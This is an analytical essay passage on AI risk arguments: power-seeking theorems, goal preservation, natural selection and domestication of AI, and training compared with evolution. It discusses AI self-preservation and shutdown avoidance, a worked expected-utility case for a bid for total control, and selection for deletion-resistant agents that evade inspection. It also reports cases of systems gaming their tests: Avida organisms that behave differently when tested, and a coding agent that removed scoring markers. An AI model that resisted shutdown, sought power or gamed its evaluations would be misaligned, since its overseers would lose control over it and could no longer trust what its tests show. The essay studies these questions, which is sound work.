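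His random agent maximizes expected utility. He assumes that every reshuffling of its utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the agent's utilities for different outcomes are independent.

Tarsney thinks this gives some support to survival as a convergent goal. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could, with some idealization, get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. In the four-outcome example, if the robot can stay on and still shut down later, staying on offers all four outcomes and is never the worse choice. When shutdown is its favourite outcome, the robot is indifferent between staying on and shutting down now. If it tosses a coin in that case, its overall probability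 of staying on is 3/4 + 1/8, or 7/8.

Gallow gets no such result because he lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. For Sia, being off and being on but idle are different worlds, and it might prefer either. The better assumption depends on the machine. A robot that cares only about delivered coffee fits Tarsney's model well, but a system trained to do as its operators ask might care a lot about whether it stops when asked.

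Even Tarsney's framework has no complete ranking of positions by power that would predict which one a random agent prefers. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney expects real options to usually involve trade-offs of this kind.

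The difficulty mostly disappears near absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent may also take risks to get it. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it leaves things as they are, while a bid for total control would bring 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It should make the bid if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. If it already expects 0.95, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. The result therefore matters most for a machine that is dissatisfied with what it has and far more capable than anyone who could stop it. It is much harder to predict what a machine will do if it has a lot to lose and is surrounded by rivals of similar strength.

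An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would have to disempower others to gain it.

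### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued in 2025 that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, goal preservation doesn't belong on Bostrom's list, though it is the item Gallow's analysis supports best. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to work for any ends.

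Their objection is about timing. Suppose a machine's goal changes at noon from making paperclips to making staples. In the morning it does everything it can to make paperclips. In the afternoon it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to serve it. They argue that the machine has not been irrational about means, because it never neglected the means to a goal it had at the time.

The natural reply is that agents often decide about such changes before they happen. Suppose that at eleven o'clock the machine can press a button that will change its goal at noon. It still wants paperclips, and it expects to make 1,000 this week if it leaves the button alone and 50 if it presses it. Pressing the button looks like an ordinary failure to take the means to its present goal. In Gallow's calculation, Sia likewise judges the change by the desires it has when it chooses. Häggström's defence of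 the paperclip maximizer uses the same reasoning.

The timing argument is more convincing when giving up a goal and ceasing to have it are the same event. Someone who has practised the piano for years may find one day that she no longer cares about becoming a pianist. She hasn't made a mistake about how to achieve her goal. But a machine facing retraining is usually more like the one with the button, because it may learn of the plan while it still has its old goal.

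Defenders of instrumental convergence also don't need a strict requirement, only a tendency for capable agents to protect their goals. An agent that often dropped its goals would be of little use for long projects. Still, if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, a machine that simply takes on a new goal isn't necessarily reasoning badly, so developers who want a system to accept correction would not be asking it to be irrational.

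### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Suppose that most agents do have some tendency to stay on and keep their options open. AI doom needs a good deal more than that. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad extends the criticism to informal arguments and separates three claims:

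- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

He thinks the doom argument relies on the last claim and that no leading defence establishes it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine could likewise find power useful and still decide that gaining it isn't worth disempowering humanity.

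The most common informal defence is that developers will probably build misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count. For the argument to work, a system must give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that it outweighs everything. Using an example of Russell's, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a model can understand what is wrong with such a plan, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own.

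One of Thorstad's three complaints about Turner's theorems is that they support the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales.

Another complaint is that a designer could apparently solve the problem by relabelling. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If nine dreams replaced shutdown in the four-outcome example, there would be twelve outcomes, and the chance that a room was best would fall from 3/4 to 1/4. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would choose to dream. A machine built to act in the outside world probably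 cares more about differences there than about which sheep it is counting. But anyone who answers Thorstad this way is no longer treating all shuffles alike and is relying on an assumption about real agents that isn't part of the theorem.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled values tell us little about an agent with particular values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit either crime, because his upbringing made him unlikely to have those values. He expects a capable system with reasonably good training to be in a similar position. The comparison supports his objection only if training also makes such values unlikely in machines.

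Thorstad's standard may also be too demanding. He takes his version of the doom argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose premise is only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. If one system were capable enough, the behaviour of a wide range of others might not matter. Tarsney observes that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't provide such a probability, but a much lower one could still be alarming.

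### Optimal policies and trained systems

The theorems describe optimal policies. Training doesn't produce these, since it adjusts a system for a limited time and in a limited range of situations. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expected their main conclusions to apply to those policies too.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, one of his original co-authors, removed several of the assumptions in 2022. They showed that the result depends on a decision procedure being retargetable, not on perfect play. A procedure is retargetable if changing its goal, or some similar setting, can redirect it towards different outcomes. In the four-outcome example, even a robot that aimed for the outcome it valued least would stay on in three quarters of cases, because the lowest-valued outcome is as likely as the highest-valued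 one to be a room. This makes the result much more general, but also harder to read as a discovery about intelligence, since the robot's choice reflects where most of the outcomes are.

A more serious gap is that the 2021 paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, reward only adjusts the system, as ratings do for a language model, and the system may end up pursuing some other goal. Turner came to believe that the paper ignores this distinction between reward and goal "super strongly", and he has written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of it.

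Some researchers defend the study of optimal behaviour because developers often use training methods that, in theory, eventually reach an optimal policy. They think anyone whose design would be unsafe at that point should explain why it will be safe before then. This is a fair demand, but an explanation may exist, since real training stops long before that point and the way it proceeds could shape a system's goals.

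Turner still likes the first paper and considers the results informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds there are. But he now doubts that training gives systems such goals by default. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) found insufficient evidence that future language models will become an existential risk on their own, without someone prompting them towards large-scale tasks. He remained concerned about misuse by states, the concentration of power, and people deliberately building agentic systems, as AI companies have since done.

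## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

Theorems about power-seeking assume an agent that already has goals, whereas the false-analogy objection concerns where goals come from. Its key premise is that machines never went through natural selection, the process that gave humans their goals. That premise is open to question because natural selection doesn't require DNA or living cells. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

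### Hendrycks's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what natural selection does require.

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: some of those differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
- Heredity: offspring tend to inherit the differences that matter.

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development already meets all three conditions for natural selection. Many different AI systems exist, some win more users and investment than others, and developers reuse features of the successful ones in new systems.

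Hendrycks expected this process to favour selfish systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, even if the agent feels no greed. A male lion that kills another male's cubs knows nothing about genes, but he leaves more offspring than a male that spares them. For AI, Hendrycks thought the pressure would come from competition between companies and between countries. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options and will sometimes win business because of it. Other companies then copy the rival or lose customers. Companies can also save money by checking their agents less. Hendrycks concluded, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, that the winning agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak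 moral constraints". If he is right, machines are acquiring an evolutionary history, and could do so quickly, since software can go through many generations in the time an animal takes for one.

A population of programs that people kept trying to delete might evolve a mechanism for noticing and avoiding deletion, just as antelopes evolved to run from lions. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models lack any such drive, because they produce text for other people's purposes and take their goals from a user's prompt. But Hendrycks's argument is about what selection could turn these models into, so it could hold even if Heylighen is right about current ones.

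### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, grant that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary in aggression, they inherit some of that variation, and people have long killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. Dogs thus meet all three conditions, and this selection has made them much meeker than wolves. Belyaev's foxes became friendly under the same kind of selection.

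Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that it applies to AI needs only Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but his prediction of selfish machines relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. They call the alternative domestication, in which people control reproduction and choose the variants they want. By this standard, domestication is a matter of degree, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are so far much closer to dogs than to cats. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

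Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for how well they kill. In both cases the danger comes from what the breeders want, so the AI systems could be dangerous without acquiring a drive of their own.

Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith to explain why AI is an atypical case of evolution. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose several dimensions show how closely a population resembles the textbook case. The table lists the dimensions that matter most for AI.

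| Dimension | Textbook evolution | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Often a redesign |
| Inheritance | From parents | From any published paper, shared program or rival product |
| Who or what selects | No one | Developers, customers and regulators |

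The differences aren't equally reassuring. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when improvements pass freely between lineages, but bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and this is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads. Large steps don't obviously make a system less selfish either. The important difference is the one in the last row. Boudry and Friederich agree that intelligent selectors would change what evolution produces even if variation were completely random.

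### Breeders under pressure

Hendrycks also claims that competition will limit what human selectors can choose, so his argument doesn't rest only on a double meaning. A company might prefer an honest agent and still buy a ruthless one because its rivals have. Darwin described a process between deliberate breeding and blind selection, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Something similar has already happened with AI. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chat service in August 2025, but many users had become so attached to the model that the company restored it to paying customers within days. The model did nothing to bring this about beyond having a manner that people liked.

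Boudry and Friederich argue that competition needn't favour dangerous designs, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer over the decades. Passengers prefer airlines that don't crash, regulators investigate accidents, and careless companies pay for them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's security failures helped to bankrupt it.

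This is good evidence against any general law that competition makes technology more dangerous, but weaker evidence about AI. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to market to keep up with a new Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded it. Correction worked, but only after accidents that were obvious, easy to attribute and small enough for the industry to survive. Hendrycks, by contrast, worries about AI agents whose faults help them avoid attention.

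Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. First, rules for reactors can target a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system could go wrong in very many ways. They answer that more uses will bring more tests, and so more selection by people. However, a test helps only against faults that someone thought to look for. Second, engineers understand reactors but largely don't understand the inner workings of their AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant and animal breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes, and occasionally produced something poisonous. In the 1960s, for example, American breeders who had been choosing potatoes for how they fried released a variety called Lenape, which made excellent crisps. They withdrew it a few years later because it contained too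 much of a natural toxin.

### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion by asking what selection acts on. In nature it acts on whole organisms, and one that can't keep itself alive long enough to breed passes nothing on, whatever its other talents. According to Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, developers of machine-learning systems select other things: parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. At no point does a system score better for having kept itself in existence. Drexler compares this to the breeding of domestic animals, which often makes them worse at surviving in the wild. (How far training resembles evolution in the goals it produces is a separate question.)

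One reply to Drexler is that he is looking at the wrong unit of selection. The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that what gets copied is a trait or a pattern of parameters, not the whole model, just as genes get copied while organisms die. Parasites evolve even though they depend on their hosts to reproduce, so AI's dependence on human developers doesn't rule out selection. This is correct, but a pattern that spreads because users like it doesn't have to make any model resist deletion. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe cocker spaniels' genes as cunningly using floppy ears to manipulate people. The description isn't false, but it adds nothing to the fact that people like floppy ears, and nobody expects this kind of selection to make spaniels dangerous.

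Drexler's claim that a drive for self-preservation "isn't even useful for performing tasks" is more doubtful. Customers who give an agent a week-long job want it to recover from a crash, restart its failed parts and keep its notes safe. They would choose a persistent agent over a fragile one without wanting it to be hard to switch off. Whether an agent can be persistent without being hard to switch off depends on its design. In a note, Drexler warns that economic pressures could produce self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it would come from particular conditions that people can change, and he contrasts it with drives that organize everything an animal does.

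He also thinks the more likely danger is that selecting AI systems for how much they please people may produce systems that are extremely good at pleasing them. He compares the result to social media, which people designed to hold attention and which turned out to be addictive. The result would be a real harm, but it differs from the harm in most AI takeover stories and doesn't require a machine with a will to survive.

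### Evolution inside computers

Digital organisms provide direct evidence of what selection does to software. The biologist Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry, and Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, brought much of this evidence into the debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warn that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in Darwin's full sense. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection.

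Tierra, the classic digital ecosystem, was started around 1990 by the ecologist Thomas Ray with a single program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The computer introduced random errors, and when its memory filled up it removed programs, generally the oldest and most faulty. Ray set no task and gave no rewards. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs took over the processor time of parasites that tried to exploit them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to the PNAS paper, Boudry accepts that such systems produce selfish replicators, deception and arms races much like those in nature.

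Ray's experiment shows that selfishness can evolve in software as well as in living things. It doesn't show how long blind selection would take to produce anything like an animal's drives in a system as complicated as a language model. His programs were tiny and ran in a sealed environment, and he designed the first one to copy itself.

Breeding software can go wrong in a different way, when experimenters specify the wrong measure of fitness and evolution finds programs that do well on it without trying to survive. *The artificial life lesson* describes examples from GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one case, it deleted the file it was supposed to match, after which the test gave every program a perfect score. In another, the test limited processor use, and GenProg produced a program that slept forever.

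The most relevant case falls between the two kinds of experiment. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of the Avida system, wanted to study evolution while keeping the digital organisms from copying themselves any faster. Joel Lehman and colleagues report, in a collection of surprising results like this one, that he had the system move each new mutant to a separate test environment, measure its copying speed, and kill it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop copying, which let them pass the test. He then randomized the inputs. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster outside it.

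Boudry and Friederich also consider whether a clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that this risks circularity, since a system would have to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness, and they know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over generations without designers noticing. Ofria's organisms had no wishes and no understanding of the test, yet variants that happened to look harmless in it survived. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because Ofria's organisms copied themselves automatically and he only removed some of them, whereas an AI company also decides what gets copied.

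Newer experiments make it harder to distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. In Cicala's simulations (*Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, 2026), self-copying arose spontaneously among programs in an environment that also posed problems. The problems affected how the programs copied themselves, and the copying changed how they evolved to solve problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that humans set the tests, so this is still breeding. He is right, but breeding didn't prevent trouble. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used a tool, and reported that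 one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring relied on.

### Resisting deletion, in numbers

A calculation shows how strong a breeder's control has to be. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI agents in a population resist deletion. In each round of deletion, a resistant agent survives with probability 0.99 and any other agent with probability 0.90. Operators then copy the survivors at random until the population returns to its original size.

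The odds of picking a resistant agent start at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Resistant agents become the majority once 1.1^n exceeds 99, after about 49 rounds. An advantage of nine percentage points is enough to produce this result, even if the agents don't want anything.

Now suppose breeders inspect the agents and remove half of the resistant ones in every round. The factor becomes 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. After ten rounds only about one agent in 39,000 is resistant, and soon there are none. The outcome depends on how many the breeders catch:

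| Share of resistant agents removed each round | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | Majority after about 49 rounds |
| 5% | 1.045 | Majority after about 105 rounds |
| 9.1% (one in 11) | 1.00 | No change |
| 50% | 0.55 | They disappear |

Breeders would need to catch only one resistant agent in ten. This supports Boudry and Friederich, as long as resistance is equally easy to detect in every agent that has it. Suppose instead that one agent in a million has a form of resistance that inspectors catch only 2 per cent of the time. Its factor is 1.1 × 0.98, or about 1.08. The ordinary resistant agents die out as before, but the well-hidden kind becomes the majority after about 184 rounds. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that in general, imperfect control over reproduction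 selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Removal also requires people to act on what they detect. Suppose resistant agents were better at their jobs, so operators made 10 per cent more copies of each. Breeders would then have to remove about 17 per cent of the resistant agents per round to keep those agents' share from growing.

How quickly selection acts depends on the length of a round. A company that releases two models a year takes almost 25 years to complete 49 rounds, which gives people plenty of time to notice what is happening, while agents that someone's software deletes and copies every hour get through them in two days.

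### The dispute over control

Müller and colleagues criticized Boudry and Friederich in their April paper. Boudry answered with the essay about brooms and a shorter letter to PNAS, which published Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) in July. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can do the removing.

Developers release some models as open weights, so anyone can download, modify and share their parameters. Müller and colleagues argue that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors choosing what to copy, the situation resembles ecology more than animal breeding. Even if companies select for docility, later users may select for virality, offensive capability or the ability to get past filters.

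Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the crops and dogs we have, often without much thought and with different tastes. He suggests that such variety makes it less likely that everyone ends up with the same selfish type of AI. If criminals breed an AI for crime, they are still the ones who set its purpose.

He is right about the concept, but many breeders can still let a trait spread that none of them wants. If a tenth of users never inspect anything, the rest keep the 50 per cent removal rate, and agents pass freely between all users, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.61, and resistance still disappears. If the careless users copy only from one another, resistant agents take over their part of the population in 49 rounds, just as they would with no breeders. Nobody can recall downloaded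 weights, so careful developers cannot correct this from outside. Having many breeders protects people from a single bad choice, but it also makes it likely that some breeders choose carelessly.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on how people judge AI systems. They argue that evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic": testers will judge a complex system by its outward behaviour because they can't read its inner workings. Such testing can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). At that rate, a million users having one conversation each would encounter about a hundred disasters.

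Boudry answers, as he and Friederich had before, that judging by outward behaviour "was characteristic of all biological domestication until recently". But Ofria's organisms, unlike potatoes, behaved differently when they were being tested. The history of breeding shows that people can shape what they don't understand, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice traits that selection had hidden from them. Boudry also cites evidence that models score better on alignment tests with each release, which he calls "domestication working as advertised". This is some evidence that breeding works, but it would be stronger if the scores reflected how models behave outside tests.

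Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also see a difference between what farmers and AI developers select for. Farmers selected for milk, wool and sugar, which didn't affect their ability to control the animal or plant. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and human control over other species depends on humans having more of it. A caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary therefore states that rising ability "may erode control".

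Boudry responds by again citing the chess engine, which decades of selection for ability haven't made harder to control. He thinks it would take deliberate programming, or thousands of generations of blind selection, to produce a desire to dominate. But control depends on a system's abilities as well as its motives. Developers now deliberately select for skill at finding security holes, which can help a system get out of a computer in a way that skill at chess can't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no known wish to be free, and their containment failed because they were good at breaking into things. More able systems are therefore harder to hold if anything turns them against their containment. This conclusion is weaker than the one Müller and colleagues draw, but it still makes mistakes in breeding more serious.

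### If AI systems went feral

Both sides accept that blind selection would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of it would produce the kind of machine Hendrycks fears. They describe an AI system that copies itself unsupervised as feral, like an animal that escapes human control and breeds freely. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

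They disagree about how close this is. The July reply cites evidence that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but accepts that this is not yet a result of evolution. For blind selection to start, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect which of them last. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), another letter to PNAS, proposes checking whether a deployed system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in them, whether it can modify these, whether anything such as engagement or evasion decides which versions survive, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Rana and Singh's question for regulators is "Can this system become a lineage?" It could settle a good part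 of this dispute case by case, because it replaces an argument over the word "Darwinian" with features an auditor can check.

Feral systems might not evolve blindly for long. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing AI variants from two other processes, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones learned or agents themselves direct the search for improvements. Szathmáry and his co-authors expect these two processes to make AI evolution alarmingly fast. Boudry and Friederich are more hopeful, concluding that highly intelligent machines would plan their own development and so escape the blind process that breeds selfishness. But the planning would serve whatever goals the machines already had. If those goals gave them a reason to avoid shutdown, they could deliberately keep or strengthen their tendency to avoid it, and the means-end argument would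 then matter more and natural selection less.

Boudry doubts that feral AI would mean the end of the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The exceptions are mostly cases where a parasite meets hosts with no history of resisting it. For example, a fungus that people helped to spread around the world has probably wiped out about 90 amphibian species. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that a replicator needn't be intelligent to do great harm, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals, and that anything that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert resources that people need. This answers LeCun's point that nobody designs AI to compete with us for resources, but only for systems that have escaped their designers'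 control.

The July exchange ends in an argument about precaution. Müller and colleagues quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people must act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That goes well beyond the declaration, which still requires the measures to be cost-effective. Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too, citing opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice, but he allows for a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes.

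The difference hardly matters for a ban on self-replicating agents, because both sides want one and it would have few downsides. It matters more for open weights and self-improving coding agents, which have large benefits but which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see as steps towards an ecosystem. Boudry thinks that somebody will probably release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose, and that people will need docile AI systems to hunt it down. That defence depends on whether breeders can tell which of their systems are docile.

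## Whether training resembles evolution

Evolution can be compared to the training of a single AI system as well as to people's choices about which systems to copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect machines to inherit human drives, but they treat human evolution as a warning. Selection for reproduction produced creatures who want food, love and status, and who use contraception. Training a system to be helpful might likewise produce one that wants something else.

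The false-analogy objection is aimed at inferences from human motives to machine motives, such as Hillis's. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare two processes, evolution and training. Their argument gives no reason to expect human-like wants and, if anything, suggests that a machine's goals will be strange, so a critic can't answer it by pointing out that machines have no ancestors. But the analogy fails if training lacks whatever made people care about things other than reproduction.

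### Organisms as executers of adaptations

On the biological side of the comparison, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". A fitness-maximizer would work out what would leave the most descendants in each new situation, whereas an adaptation-executer does whatever worked for its ancestors, even where it no longer works. Selection can't tailor an animal's behaviour to a particular situation, because it acts only through how many offspring earlier animals left.

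LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste buds as an example. If taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now live with cheap chocolate.

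The same thing happens in animals with little intelligence. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach at night is usually the sea. If there is a lit road beside the beach, they crawl inland towards the lights.

### The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use sweeteners to show how far a creature's desires can drift from what selection favoured. Sugar provided energy, so ancestors who liked sweet things did better. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection favoured well-fed animals would probably not have predicted a demand for food without nourishment. Contraception is a starker case, because it prevents reproduction itself.

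Soares gave a similar example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Liking sweet and fatty food once led people to eat well, but this changed when they learned to make Oreos and Doritos. He argued that a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them survive became a large one when their technology improved. On this view, a helpful AI may be helpful only because it doesn't yet have other ways to achieve its goals.

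The people who developed the contraceptive pill understood how reproduction works, but that knowledge didn't make them want more children. Couples who use the pill aren't motivated by their genetic fitness, and a machine that understood what people meant, as Pinker expects, might likewise not be motivated to act on that understanding.

Some critics deny that people departed from evolution's "goal" at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased our fitness. There are more than 8 billion people and perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The book's online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, answers that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, most tyrants never tried to father thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

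Both observations are true. The size of the human population shows how well human drives have served reproduction so far, while men's limited interest in donating to sperm banks shows that those drives aim at something other than reproduction. Someone worried about AI has more reason to care about the second, because a system's record under old conditions is weak evidence of what it will do under new ones. But the first is still a useful corrective, because the mismatch between human wants and reproduction hasn't come close to wiping out our genes.

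### How gradient descent changes a network

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeats four steps.

1. The network processes some examples and produces outputs.
2. A formula called the loss function measures how far those outputs are from the desired ones.
3. The computer calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
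4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, and the loss, the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. Training a large language model uses the same procedure to adjust billions of parameters at once.

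When there is no single right answer, developers use reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a reward, and gradient descent makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The feedback is coarser because one score may cover a long series of actions.

Mutations are random, and natural selection acts on them without any calculation of slopes. How well an organism with a given mutation fares also depends on its other genes and on luck.

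| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is in a population | The parameters of one network |
| How often | Once a generation, or every 20 years or more in humans | Many thousands of times in a training run |
| Feedback | How many offspring each organism leaves | An estimated direction of improvement for every parameter |
| Who can inspect and correct the result | No one | Developers, who can test copies, change the data or rewards, and start again |

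Genes also do a different job from parameters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Instead, it builds a brain that learns, with circuits that make some experiences rewarding. A network's parameters correspond more closely to the connections in a brain than to the genome. The genome's nearest counterpart is the code that sets up the training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical blog post, argues that training produces an actual AI, whereas evolution produces a type of organism, and each individual's brain still has to develop.

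### Pope and Belrose's criticism

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks these differences invalidate the comparison. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) mainly criticizes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable and escape their developers' control, much as human abilities outran biological evolution. Pope calculated that a brain making two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Nearly everything that animals learned died with them until human culture let people pass more of it on. Pope argues that human abilities leapt because culture removed this bottleneck, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck.

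*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that this is misleading about evolutionary history. Animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn nut-cracking from their elders. This makes the contrast less sharp, though humans remain far ahead.

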